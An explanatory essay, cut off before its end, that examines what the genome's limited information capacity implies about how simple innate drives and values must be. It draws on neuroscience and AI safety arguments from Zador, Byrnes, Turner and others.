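# What the genomic bottleneck implies about how simple innate values must be

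## What is the genomic bottleneck, and what is meant by an innate value?

The genomic bottleneck is the limit that the genome's small information capacity puts on what an animal's brain can inherit before it learns anything. The human genome takes up about as much storage as an hour of streaming video, while a complete wiring diagram of one adult human brain would take up several hundred thousand times as much. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador named the limit in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019). Several neuroscientists and AI safety researchers have since used it to argue that the human genome had no room for detailed goals. They conclude that evolution must have supplied a compact set of reward signals and learning biases (inborn tendencies to attend to, associate or remember some things more readily than others), from which adult values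 grow.

### Counting the bits

DNA is a sequence of chemical letters, each of which is one of four kinds. Picking one of four takes two yes-or-no choices, so each position holds at most 2 bits. The Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium (2022), in *The complete sequence of a human genome*, counted 3.055 billion positions without the Y chromosome. Including the Y brings the total to about 3.1 billion.

The brain's wiring consists of synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell, or neuron, passes signals to another. A human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and something like 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) synapses. A full wiring list must identify the target neuron for every synapse, and identifying one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits.

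- Genome: 3.1 × 10⁹ positions × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits, about 775 megabytes
- Wiring: 10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 460 terabytes

The list of the brain's connections is about 600,000 times too long for the genome. Even the genome's 775 megabytes is an upper limit, since biologists have found a function for only part of our DNA. Zador, who made this calculation, puts the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more, slightly more than his own figures give. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a later paper from his laboratory, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) put it at five to six orders of magnitude for the cortex alone.

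None of the brain figures is firm. The usual count of 86 billion neurons rests on four brains, as Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out, and the published data support an average anywhere between 61 and 99 billion. That hardly matters here. Going from 100 billion down to 61 billion shortens each address by less than one bit and cuts the synapse total by two fifths. Synapses per neuron are a bigger unknown: Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, worked with values from 1,000 to 30,000, and estimated that a bare map of connections would need between 0.14 and 29 petabytes. Even the low end is about 180,000 times the size of the genome. (A much larger figure, 10²² bits, appears in *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025), which sets aside one bit for every possible pair of neurons, connected or not.)

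Very small animals don't have this problem. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. A table of which neurons connect to which needs about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold some 200 million, so it could specify every connection. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring. The human genome is only about thirty times bigger than the worm's.

### Rules instead of a wiring diagram

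According to Zador, parents pass on to their children a set of rules for growing a brain. Very short rules can produce a very large structure. For example, a single instruction to link each neuron to its four closest neighbors would lay out a simple grid of any size. Real brains seem to use many copies of similar circuits, which also saves space in the genome.

Zador nevertheless thinks most animal behavior is innate. A colt walks within hours and a spider hunts from birth, far too early for either to have learned much. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different length and complexity, and pups raised by a foster mother of the other species still dig like their biological parents. The genome is too small to list a mammal's neural connections one by one, but it can still encode elaborate inborn behavior, provided the circuits behind that behavior are regular enough to compress.

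He also suspects that the bottleneck is beneficial. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than forty times the size of ours, so a larger human genome was presumably possible. A small genome may favor generic wiring rules that carry over to new situations, much as a straight line through a few noisy points often predicts the next point better than a curve that passes through all of them.

Shuvaev and colleagues tested the idea on artificial neural networks, using a small network of fewer than 2,000 adjustable numbers, the "genome", to generate the roughly 636,000 connection strengths and other settings of a larger network that reads handwritten digits. The larger network got 94% of digits right before any training of its own, against about 98% for an ordinary trained one. This shows that a short code can carry a good deal of ready-made skill, at least at 322-fold compression, though the gap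 between genome and brain is far wider. The method also copies what the large network has learned back into the "genome", which they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) also reports heavy compression in recurrent networks, whose signals loop back on themselves.

These experiments are about skill, though, and the researchers chose the goals. To get from wiring to wants takes some vocabulary from another field.

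### Rewards, drives and learned values

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a score. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) sets out the standard picture, in which an agent senses the state of its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward signal. The reward function is the rule that turns states into these numbers. The agent adjusts its policy, or way of choosing actions, to maximize the expected total of future rewards. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ a little below 1.

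Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them. Many learning programs therefore also learn to predict the total future reward, and treat a rise in that prediction as a reward. Similarly, a sound that regularly comes before food becomes rewarding to an animal. Psychologists call such a sound a secondary reinforcer, to distinguish it from primary rewards such as the food.

A girl who grows up to love baking gets a reward signal from sugar the first time she tastes it, and hunger makes food more rewarding. Her liking for sweetness and her hunger are both innate drives, that is, components of the reward function her brain comes with. The smell of a warm oven means nothing to her at first, but it becomes pleasant once it has preceded cake often enough. Twenty years later she gets up at five to tend a sourdough starter, cares about the texture of the crumb, and gives most of the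 bread away. Her love of baking is a learned value, something she has come to care about through experience. No gene refers to ovens, and she can want to bake without being hungry.

Repeated pairing with sugar probably cannot explain all of that. Praise, company and curiosity may have contributed as much. Barto counts rewards for curiosity and for gaining skill as part of the primary reward function, because much evidence shows that animals explore and play even when doing so has never brought them food or relief. So even in this everyday case, it is unclear how long a list of drives must be to account for adult values.

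Barto distinguishes a reward, which is an object or event such as a cake, a coin or a pat on the back, from the reward signal that the nervous system produces in response. All primary reward signals arise inside the animal. The learner in the theory is only one component of the animal, and its "environment" includes the rest of the body. In an experiment Barto describes, rats that had learned to run down an alley for food while hungry ran more slowly as soon as the experimenter tested them well fed, before they had any chance to discover that the food was now less satisfying. The change in the rats' internal state had changed how much the same food was worth to them.

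A programmer writes an artificial agent's reward function, but an animal's has to be built during development from instructions that fit in the genome, so the genomic bottleneck applies to innate values.

In the narrow sense, an "innate value" is an innate drive. The phrase can mislead because the genome contributes much more than drives to what a person ends up caring about, including reflexes, the brain's layout and developmental timing, and the learning biases mentioned above. Together these make up the innate specification, of which the reward function is one part.

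### A learning part and a steering part

Much of the later debate relies on the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's account of where in the brain an inherited reward function would sit. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026) and its companion essay *Two subsystems* (2026), he divides the brain according to whether a part must learn before it is useful.

The learning subsystem, more than 90% of the brain by volume, is mainly the cortex (the folded outer sheet), the striatum (a group of structures deep beneath it), the hippocampus (which is important for memory) and the cerebellum (at the back of the head). Byrnes thinks that these parts start life with outputs that are useless to the animal and improve only with experience. In his view, the genome does not supply the learned content. This is a narrower claim than the old blank slate, because he thinks the learning rules, the large-scale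 layout and settings such as how fast each region learns are all innate and could be complicated.

The steering subsystem is mostly the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, temperature and hormones, together with the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. Genes largely fix its wiring. It runs reflexes by itself: in mice, a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to one that makes the mouse run. It also sends the learning subsystem its reward signals and other teaching signals. Byrnes uses this to explain how a squirrel and a person, with broadly similar learning machinery, come to want such different things. Burying nuts is rewarding for one and social standing for the other. (He adds that this is an oversimplification.)

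The steering subsystem processes sensory input separately from the cortex, since a fixed circuit cannot rely on patterns the cortex has yet to learn. For vision, it uses the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure that responds to simple cues like motion. An adult's concepts, such as debt or popularity, are in the learning subsystem. An explicit goal like getting out of debt therefore comes from a combination of innate drives and learned concepts, and Byrnes does not count it as a drive.

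This hypothesis is contested, and Byrnes himself is unsure how close it is to mainstream opinion. Many evolutionary psychologists hold that the cortex contains inborn, specialized modules, and other researchers liken it to a network that evolution has already trained. Zador discusses learning and innateness across the brain as a whole and does not consider such a division. Some evidence from newborns favors Byrnes. He cites a 2023 review in which Blumberg and Adolph argue that the cortex does not control eye, face, head and limb movements at birth and gains control slowly over the first year and beyond. Other findings fit either view. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see one, which Zador takes as a sign of innate face processing. Byrnes can accept that and attribute it to the brainstem, because the behavior alone does not show which part of the brain produced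 it.

Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from how many other facts the hypothesis has helped him explain. That is a reason to take it seriously, but weaker evidence than a direct test. Adam Marblestone, who argues for the theory in the magazine *Asterisk*, still calls it "far from validated in its details".

Byrnes's division may also remind readers of the triune brain, a theory that Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularized in the 1960s and 1970s. It held that evolution added a "limbic" layer to a reptilian core, and then added the neocortex. Biologists have since discarded the theory because the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had forerunners of all three layers. Byrnes acknowledges the resemblance, but he doesn't divide the brain by age. He considers both subsystems ancient and says both have grown more elaborate since. He also puts the hypothalamus and the hippocampus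 in different subsystems, whereas MacLean grouped them together.

More important for values, Byrnes thinks every motivation ultimately traces back to the steering subsystem, including the wish to understand the universe or to be fair. He therefore disagrees with people who locate greed and lust in an "old brain" and credit the cortex with finer aspirations.

### Three meanings of "simple"

Someone who infers from the bottleneck that our innate values must be simple could mean three different things. The first is that the innate specification has a short description length, which is the number of bits in its shortest description in a given language. The second is that it consists of only a few items, say a dozen drives. The third is that it is easy to find, so that a scientist could work it out or an engineer could copy it.

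A short specification need not have few items or be easy to find. A thousand drives that each took a kilobyte to describe would fill one megabyte, less than a seven-hundredth of the genome's capacity. Marblestone expects the steering subsystem to hold a lot of content specific to each species, partly because of the variety of cell types in that part of the brain. Conversely, a single drive might depend on a detector that takes a long description. A short specification can also be hard to find. A random 128-bit password, for example, takes up 16 bytes, and nobody can guess it. Byrnes thinks human kindness and fairness rest on social drives in the steering subsystem, but he says that nobody knows how the brain implements them and that the circuitry may turn out to be "a frightfully complicated mess".

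## Is the genome too small to hold detailed goals?

In chapter 4 of *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins suggested that genes could give an animal a short list of rewards and punishments and leave the rest to learning. In his example, sweet tastes, orgasm, mild temperatures and a smiling child count as nice, while pain, nausea, an empty stomach and a screaming child count as nasty. The animal repeats whatever led to the nice things and avoids whatever led to the nasty ones.

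Dawkins saw two advantages in this. The genes need far fewer detailed rules, and the animal can cope with changes that no rule anticipated. There is a price, since an inborn taste for sweetness also leads people to saccharin, and to too much sugar where sugar is plentiful. But neither advantage depends on the genome running out of room. People who argue from the genomic bottleneck add that claim, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

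1. The genome can hold only a small amount of information about the brain.
2. A detailed specification of an adult's goals would take up more than that.
3. Whatever the genome has no room for has to come from learning.
4. So the genome supplies only a compact reward function and some learning biases, and adult goals grow out of these.

Premise 1 is true on any reasonable count. The main problem is premise 2, because the size of a specification depends on how one writes the goals down.

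### The gene shortage

An earlier version of the argument counted genes instead of bits. Textbooks had long put the number of human genes at 100,000. The first analyses of the human genome, in 2001, cut that estimate to about a third. The new figure was uncomfortably close to the roundworm's 19,098 genes and the fruit fly's 13,601, as the journalist Nicholas Wade reported in *Genome's Riddle*. Three years later, NHGRI's *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Describes Finished Human Genome Sequence* (2004) lowered the human estimate again, to between 20,000 and 25,000.

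The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote of a "gene shortage" in 2000. In *Genes and Cultures*, Ehrlich and Feldman (2003) used the idea to argue against the inborn modules that evolutionary psychologists attribute to the human mind. One such psychologist had predicted that women in any newly discovered culture would want men who were dependable, generous and ambitious. Ehrlich and Feldman doubted that genes could specify such detailed preferences. By their count, people have only three times as many genes as fruit flies, yet compose sonatas and build hydrogen bombs. They concluded that genes build a brain with an enormous capacity to learn, and that culture accounts for most of the rest.

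Gene counts are a poor guide to what an animal can do. The fruit fly has about 5,500 fewer genes than the roundworm but several hundred times as many neurons. The psychologist Gary Marcus explained why in *The Birth of the Mind* (2004). Each gene contains a recipe for a protein and the conditions for when and where a cell should make it, much like an IF-THEN line in a computer program. Many of these proteins switch other genes on or off. In an earlier essay, *How can a small number of genes build a complex mental machine?* (2002), Marcus described the gene pax-6, which sets off a cascade of about 2,500 genes that build an eye. When the biologist Walter Gehring triggered pax-6 on a fruit fly's antenna, the fly grew an extra eye there.

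The anthropologist Edward Hagen, in *Controversies surrounding evolutionary psychology*, added that a shortage of genes would also rule out most of the body. If people have 30,000 to 60,000 genes and each adaptation needs 100 of its own, there can be only 300 to 600 adaptations, fewer than anatomists and physiologists have already found. Ehrlich and Feldman did extend their argument to the body, writing that there are too few genes to control each column of cells in a growing spine, so growth has to rely on feedback from the environment. Hagen's answer to the shortage was that genes work in combination. Four genes can form 15 different combinations, and 30,000 genes can form about 10⁸⁶ different sets of 25.

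This second reply is weaker than it seems, because combining genes doesn't create storage. Specifying one set of 25 genes out of 30,000 takes nearly 290 bits, which the DNA has to hold. Still, at 290 bits each, a thousand adaptations would need only about 36 kilobytes to specify which genes take part. Hagen's conclusion that the genome has room for hundreds or thousands of psychological adaptations therefore looks reasonable as far as storage goes, but the calculation doesn't show whether evolution built them.

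Ehrlich and Feldman granted that a handful of genes might in theory program millions of behaviors, but they argued that evolution could then hardly change one behavior by itself. They compared the genes to a mountain stream that creates an intricate delta when it reaches a floodplain. Altering the stream disturbs every channel, while throwing rocks into one channel, which represents changing the environment, can divert that channel alone. Most genes affect several traits, and children tend to inherit neighboring genes together, so selection for a preference for tall mates might also spread a nearby gene that makes childhood cancer more likely.

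This is a better argument than the gene count, but it concerns how independently evolution can adjust different traits and would apply to a genome of any size. In a comment printed with Ehrlich and Feldman's article, the anthropologist Thomas Schoenemann also complained that they had confused the claim that genes influence a set of behaviors with the claim that a different gene specifies each one.

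### A few thousand lines of code

In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, a December 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he had been puzzled that so little information passes through the genome and yet produces an intelligent animal. (He gave the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, about four times the real figure.) He suggested that the puzzle goes away if evolution's main discovery was a good reward function, because a reward function can be a single line of Python code, and a thousand such lines take up hardly any space. Marblestone agreed that this could be a very compact solution.

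Byrnes makes a similar estimate for the hypothalamus. He guesses that a reasonably complete description of what it does, in pseudocode (an informal program for human readers), would take a few thousand lines, and certainly not millions. A typical rule might be that an animal close to starvation should have less sex drive, tolerate more pain and find eating more rewarding. Byrnes says his confidence is low, but he points out that only 25,000 genes have to build the entire brain and body. His estimate is therefore weaker as independent evidence that the reward function is small, because it relies partly on the genome being small, measured only by gene count.

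Suppose he is right anyway. At 50 characters per line and one byte per character, 5,000 lines take up 250,000 bytes. A fairer count of the genome includes only the DNA whose sequence matters to survival and reproduction. In 2014, Chris Rands and colleagues looked for stretches where insertions and deletions build up more slowly than expected by chance, and estimated that natural selection is now preserving about 8.2% of the human genome.

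- DNA under selection: 8.2% of 3.1 × 10⁹ positions × 2 bits = 5.1 × 10⁸ bits, about 64 megabytes
- Pseudocode: 5,000 lines × 50 bytes = 0.25 megabytes

The 5,000 lines would fill 0.4% of the available space, which has room for about 1.3 million lines. The gap is slightly wider under a newer estimate from the Zoonomia project, which compared the genomes of 240 mammal species and found in 2023 that at least 10.7% of the human genome, or about 83 megabytes, is under selection. However, both totals count a full 2 bits for every position, even though more than one letter would work at many positions.

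So the reward function that Patel and Byrnes have in mind fits easily in the genome. But one a hundred times longer would fit too, so this isn't evidence that the real one is that short. We can't infer from storage capacity alone whether people have ten innate drives or ten thousand.

### Would an adult's goals fit?

If a person's goals consist of particular connections between neurons, premise 2 is clearly true. Even if only one in a thousand of the brain's synapses were involved in what the person values, listing those synapses would take 460 gigabytes, about 7,000 times what the DNA under selection can hold.

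Goals take up much less space when written in words. A novel of 100,000 words fills about 0.6 megabytes, so 64 megabytes would hold more than a hundred novels. A person could write down everything they care about, with reasons, in much less space than one novel, so length alone wouldn't keep such a list out of the genome.

One fair objection is that her list is short only because the reader already knows what bread, friends and mornings are. A genome that had to supply all her concepts as well as her goals might well run out of room, but the concepts would take up the space and the goals would add little. The objection also changes the problem from one of size to one of reference, because the genes would somehow have to refer to things the brain has yet to learn about. That would be difficult even with unlimited storage.

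Marcus describes an experiment that helps to separate limited storage in the genome from other reasons for learning. The ecologist Stephen Emlen raised three groups of indigo buntings, which navigate by the stars, in a planetarium. Birds that had never seen stars later headed off in random directions, while those that had seen a normal sky oriented themselves normally. The third group had seen a sky that turned around the star Betelgeuse, and behaved as if Betelgeuse marked north. Buntings evidently inherit a way of finding the point around which the stars turn, and learn from the sky where that point is.

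Marcus finds it hard to imagine that nature would give a bird anything as detailed as a star atlas, since a bird has fewer than 50,000 genes and there are billions of stars. Here he is counting genes himself, but a usable star map contains little information when measured in bits. About 9,000 stars are visible to the naked eye from somewhere on Earth. Storing each star's position to a tenth of a degree takes 23 bits, and 3 more are enough for its brightness, so the whole map takes about 30 kilobytes.

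An inherited map would also go out of date, because the Earth's axis wobbles slowly and, over thousands of years, the sky's center of rotation drifts from one star to another. A bird avoids this problem if it finds the center by watching the sky turn. As Dawkins argued, learning lets animals cope with change, and this is probably a bigger reason that they learn than the size of the genome. Even with far more DNA, the baker could not have inherited knowledge of her shop or her friends, because they did not exist when her genes evolved.

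### What the line count leaves out

The comparison between 0.25 and 64 megabytes overstates the room for goals in at least two ways. First, the same DNA has to build the rest of the body. Marblestone told Patel that much of the genome goes toward making a working cell that can get energy, recycle waste and copy itself, and in these respects we have a lot in common with yeast. Second, the genome must specify the brain's learning algorithm and general layout, as well as inborn systems for sight, hearing, touch and navigation. When Patel asked how many DNA letters were used for the brain, Marblestone said he didn't know.

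If a tenth of the DNA under selection were available for innate drives and the circuits that serve them, that would be 6.4 megabytes, or about 25 times what Byrnes's lines need. If only a hundredth were available, his lines would take up about two fifths of the space, and storage would start to be a constraint. No one has measured the share, so a tight limit is possible but unproven.

The other omission is the subroutines, the separate pieces of code that a line calls on. "If a face is looking at you, pay attention" is one short line, but some circuit has to detect faces. Dawkins's list has the same gap, since it includes "smiling child" but not the information needed to recognize one. The compressed digit-reading network of Shuvaev and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much space a detector needs. At 4 bytes each, its nearly 2,000 numbers take up about 8 kilobytes, as much as 160 lines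 of pseudocode. A thousand detectors of that size would need 8 megabytes, which is 32 times as much as the 5,000 lines themselves and would fit into 64 megabytes but not into 6.4.

Real detectors probably share parts. Patel noticed that a spider reflex and the circuits for love would both have to connect to the same inborn visual system, in which case the genome specifies most of that system only once. Sharing with the body can also save space. Marcus points out that the cell division and migration that build the body also build the brain. The genes for these processes can be counted either as space unavailable for drives or as help that takes up no extra space, so it is hard to say how much of the genome any particular drive needs.

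### The genome as a compressed model

The geneticist Kevin Mitchell and the computer scientist Nick Cheney doubt that DNA divides into parts with separate jobs. In *The Genomic Code* (2024), they compare the genome to the middle of an autoencoder, a kind of artificial neural network. The network is trained to compress many images, say of horses, through a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct them. This layer is too small to hold each horse's details, so the network comes to store what horses have in common as a small set of numbers called latent variables. The second half, the decoder, can then turn these numbers into a picture of a horse that never existed.

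In their analogy, evolution does the compressing, the DNA letters are the latent variables, and the growing embryo is the decoder. They agree that the genome is too small to specify the number, type and position of every cell. Instead, it makes some developmental paths more likely than others. DNA directly encodes only how strongly various molecules stick to one another. Those affinities determine which genes are active in which cells, and most traits depend on a great many of them together. In a related comparison, Marcus had argued that a painter who wants to paint a certain kind of tree has much less to remember than one who must paint a particular pine from memory.

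Much of an animal's development doesn't need to be specified in its genome. Proteins fold, membranes stretch and cells stick together according to the laws of physics. The egg also contains proteins that start reading the DNA, although the mother's own genome directed their production. As the embryo's cells divide and specialize, they build new machinery that reads different parts of the same genome. Random molecular noise settles some of the remaining details, so even genetically identical animals turn out somewhat different.

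If this picture is right, the size of the genome limits how many different animals a genome could specify, but not how intricate any one of them can be. Similarly, a few lines of code can print a million digits of pi, but most sequences of a million digits can't be produced by a program that short.

Premise 3 therefore needs amending, because physics and chance, rather than learning, supply some of what the genome leaves out. This matters less for goals than for anatomy. Physics shapes membranes the same way in every species, but it doesn't tend to make an animal fond of its young or wary of snakes. If a goal suits a species' circumstances, selection on genes or some kind of learning, including learning from other people, must have helped produce it.

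The line counts also become harder to interpret. Five thousand lines of pseudocode describe what a circuit does, in a language people invented for their own convenience. Mitchell and Cheney's account doesn't require the genome to contain anything that corresponds to a line, and nobody knows how to convert lines into DNA letters. A rule that is awkward to state in Python might take little genetic information to grow, or the reverse. The 0.25 megabytes are best treated as a rough indication that the amount of information needed is not enormous.

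Mitchell and Cheney also respond to the objection about the river delta, that evolution could not change one trait without disturbing others if most genetic variants affect many traits. Animal breeders regularly make such changes by selecting for a combination of variants that all push the chosen trait the same way, while the variants' effects on other traits largely cancel out. Some artificial networks that generate faces behave similarly. A user can add glasses or change the person's age and leave the rest of the face alone, even though no single number in the network represents glasses. Mitchell and Cheney expect this kind of independence to evolve where different features of the environment have varied separately.

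So far this is an analogy, and they list as open questions what the genome's "data format" is and how evolution selects the variants responsible for a success. The breeding results are solid evidence that selection can adjust traits one at a time, at least those that breeders measure. Differences in burrow length among deer mice suggest that this is also true of some inborn behavior. It is unknown how far this extends to human preferences, such as the taste in husbands that Ehrlich and Feldman mocked.

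## Can genes attach a reward to something the brain has yet to learn?

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that innate values must be fairly simple because genes cannot wire a fear or a reward to a concept that each brain has to learn. Many of the things people care about, such as death, family and status, are concepts of this kind. Turner thinks genes cannot target them because the neurons that come to represent each one differ unpredictably from one brain to the next. His argument has little to do with the genome's size.

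He started from an engineering problem. Suppose engineers want to build an AI that values trees for their own sake. They could let it learn about the world and reward it according to how many trees it believes there are. But they have to write the reward function before training, when the network has no concept of a tree. The concept will end up somewhere among a huge number of learned connections, in a format no one can predict, so they can't write a program in advance to read off the count.

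Turner thinks that genes face the same obstacle:

1. A person's concepts are probably in the cortex, and the cortex probably starts out with random connections.
2. The concept of death therefore forms in different neurons in different people. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person.
3. To make people fear death directly, genes would have to build a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death and otherwise stays quiet.
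4. That circuit would need input from the neurons that represent death, and genes cannot specify which ones those will be.

By the same reasoning, he ruled out built-in detectors for thoughts about seeking power, cheating on a partner, falling for a scam or meeting someone of higher status. Sensory signals are different because they arrive at fixed places. Genes could connect a detector for cute faces to the retinal ganglion cells, which carry the eye's output to the brain, and have the detector trigger a reward.

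Turner accepted that genes influence how people feel about death, since they help build the whole brain, including its concepts, much as a programmer's training code indirectly produces everything in a trained network. He argued that at least one of three things must be true: genes can locate learned concepts in a way that AI engineers could copy, they can locate them in a way that wouldn't work for AI, or they cannot directly access most of the concepts that matter to people. He favored the third explanation.

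Step 1 is the contested hypothesis that the cortex learns from scratch, although Turner thinks the conclusion could hold without it. The argument also depends partly on genome size, because a genome large enough to list every connection could put the concept of death in the same neurons in everyone. But if the cortex has to learn, for whatever reason, a few more megabytes of DNA would not determine where a concept ends up.

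### The mouse and the dark disk

Byrnes makes a parallel argument in *Two subsystems* about the brainstem circuit that makes a mouse run from an approaching bird. Researchers study this reaction with the "looming test", which *An ethologically relevant paradigm to assess defensive response* credits to Yilmaz and Meister. A dark disk grows rapidly on a gray background, like a bird diving from overhead, and the mouse runs or freezes. *Genetic activation of ERK2 recapitulates core neurodevelopmental features of Rasopathy syndromes* summarizes the circuit. Retinal ganglion cells connect directly to the superior colliculus, where certain neurons' activity reflects how important the disk seems. Those neurons excite cells in another midbrain region, the periaqueductal gray, and these cells start the escape once their input passes a threshold.

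The mouse also has a visual cortex, but Byrnes argues that genes could not have used it for this job. The visual cortex learns whatever patterns appear in the animal's visual input, which may or may not include one that corresponds to expanding dark shapes overhead. Even if it learns such a pattern, genes could not connect it to the running circuit, because the cells that represent it are not predetermined.

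Other senses have a similar pair of systems. Taste signals go to a nucleus in the lower brainstem as well as to the cortex. In fruit flies, smell signals go both to the mushroom body, which Byrnes considers related to our cortex, and to a separate structure called the lateral horn. Byrnes says he would deliberately put both systems into an AI, although the neuroscientist David Linden has cited this kind of duplication as an example of clumsy design.

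The mouse circuit is good evidence that genes can attach a reaction to a simple visual cue, but weaker evidence that genes could not have used the cortex to do it. An escape response has to work the first time, as Byrnes points out, and that would favor a hardwired midbrain route even if the right cortical cells were easy to find. The visual and prefrontal cortices also send signals to the superior colliculus that adjust the escape. So paths from learned content to innate circuits already exist, but we still need to explain how signals for the right content come to travel along them.

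### Sutskever's question

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, raised the same problem in a November 2025 interview with Patel. He finds it easy to see how evolution could make people want food that smells good. A smell is a chemical, and genes can connect smell sensors to the dopamine neurons, which are involved in reward. But no sensor detects social standing, so the brain has to work out who respects whom from many pieces of information. Yet people very reliably care about their standing, including many with serious mental or emotional problems, and Sutskever believes that such desires evolved fairly recently. He said he knew of no good hypothesis for how evolution produced them.

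In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of feeling hurt when his acquaintance Rita makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. To understand the insult, he has to know who Rita is, something about politics, and how people imply things without stating them, all of which he learned. The puzzle is how genes could connect the relevant neurons to an innate drive. If the brain learns the connection, it still needs some signal that indicates when it has got it right. Byrnes thinks the problem has a solution, but he grants that someone could conclude instead that the cortex doesn't learn from scratch.

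Byrnes doubts that children learn to want standing just because admiration brings them help and treats. He observes that they crave admiration remarkably early, even when it gets them nothing. He would also be happier to hear that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him. These observations are informal, and they don't rule out learning, because a value learned early in life can outlast the benefits that led to it.

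Another possibility is that the drive responds only to simple cues such as smiles and tone of voice. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* argues that this doesn't fit how people behave. They carry out plans over years to gain prestige, and they seem to want status itself, or at least more than a set of cues that would stop working when the environment changed. (By contrast, the essay says male sexual preferences do look like a bundle of desires for nearly sensory features.) The essay's account of status is a fair description of the adult value, but it leaves open what the genes supplied. They could still have supplied something simple, since the baker's liking for sweetness was crude too and she ended up caring about the texture of the crumb.

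### Identifying a concept by examples

One reader of Turner's essay replied that the genome doesn't need to specify where a concept will form if it can supply a few examples of it. Suppose the genome stored a handful of compressed pictures of trees. Once the brain had developed, some process could find the neuron that responded most strongly to those pictures and connect it to a reward. The pictures would only have to distinguish the tree neuron from other neurons, not define exactly what counts as a tree. They would take up little space, since ten black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 dots fit into a kilobyte.

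The reader thought this could work for death as well. Death follows severe illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to do anything. None of these clues is exact, but together they might be enough to identify it. The reader added that this would explain why people's values become unclear in unfamiliar cases, since a few examples don't set a sharp boundary.

Turner agreed that such a genome could exist in principle. He compared the idea to proposals in AI safety that sound plausible but fail when someone tries them, and gave a 4–8% chance that such methods explain a significant part of human mental life. He also objected that several of the clues, such as becoming powerless, are abstract concepts that genes would have just as much trouble locating.

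Another critic of the proposal pointed out that adults often have to tell children that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep. If genes had wired an aversion to the concept, the aversion should appear as soon as a child understands what death is. People may fear death because it would end everything else they care about. The first reader conceded that the fear could come from other fears, and expected genes to hardwire only a few things. Fear of death is therefore not a very good test, and concern for social standing would be a better one because it is harder to explain as a product of other concerns.

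The search is the least realistic part of the proposal, since it is hard to see how a brain would show itself stored pictures and compare the responses of billions of cells. A simpler process could achieve much the same result. An innate detector could respond to a rough shape whenever one was in view, while connections from the cortical cells active at that moment grew stronger. Byrnes's trained predictors work similarly.

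Newly hatched geese may do something similar. As Byrnes describes it, they become attached to a conspicuous object that they see 13 to 16 hours after hatching. This is almost always their mother, but it can be a boot or a box. One would expect this mistake if genes supplied a crude cue and left the brain to learn the rest. Turner accepts that genes can produce such attachments, but says they don't count against his argument because they start from something the animal can see. His reply is consistent, but it narrows his conclusion a good deal, because the gosling still becomes attached to one particular goose that no gene describes.

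### Do concepts form in predictable places?

Sutskever speculated that genes might specify something like GPS coordinates in the brain and attach a reward to activity there, since brain regions are in roughly the same place in most people, but he then rejected the idea. Patel objected that other senses take over the visual areas in people born blind, yet he would be surprised if blind people didn't want others to like them. Turner had made a similar point in 2022. If the concept of a person forms somewhere very different in a blind person's brain, a circuit that checks the usual place will miss it, so such a circuit can't be what makes people care about one another.

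Brain scans give this reply less support than Turner expected. According to *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication*, Bedny and colleagues found that thinking about other people's mental states activates the same regions in sighted adults and in adults blind from birth. *Social cognition in the blind brain* (Arioli, Ricciardi and Cattaneo, 2020) combined 17 brain-imaging studies in which 212 people blind from early life listened to voices or stories, or felt models of faces. It concluded that the large-scale layout of the "social brain" is preserved without vision, though activity shifts somewhat toward the left hemisphere.

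But their evidence is mixed. A formal test for areas active in both the blind and the sighted group found none. Arioli and colleagues attribute this to the small number of studies, which is plausible because 15 of the 17 studies reported shared areas. When they pooled both groups, activity clustered in the right temporal lobe and the neighboring part of the parietal lobe.

A region can also depend on learning to develop and still form in a standard place. *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* notes that the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the brain that responds strongly to faces, varies little in location among adults. But newborn macaques have no face areas and need experience with faces to develop them. The review *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* attributes areas like these to an innate, general-purpose layout that organizes itself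 in response to the environment. If that is right, step 2 of Turner's argument does not follow from step 1.

Sutskever considered another fact more damaging to his idea. Some people lose half of their brain to surgery in childhood, and all the usual regions then develop in the remaining half. This rules out a single fixed location, but not a wiring rule that applies on both sides of the brain, which seems possible because the same genes build both hemispheres.

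The bigger difficulty is precision. The main cluster in Arioli and colleagues' pooled analysis covers about 6 cubic centimeters. Cortex has tens of thousands of neurons per cubic millimeter, so a region that size would contain more than a hundred million. A reward wired to the whole region might make it pleasant to think about people in general, but it could hardly distinguish Rita's contempt from her admiration, since both would presumably activate the region.

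### Choosing the place in advance

In 2022, Turner put the chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought at 4%, then 8%, then 3%. In October 2024, he raised it to 30% because of an experiment on artificial networks that he had helped run.

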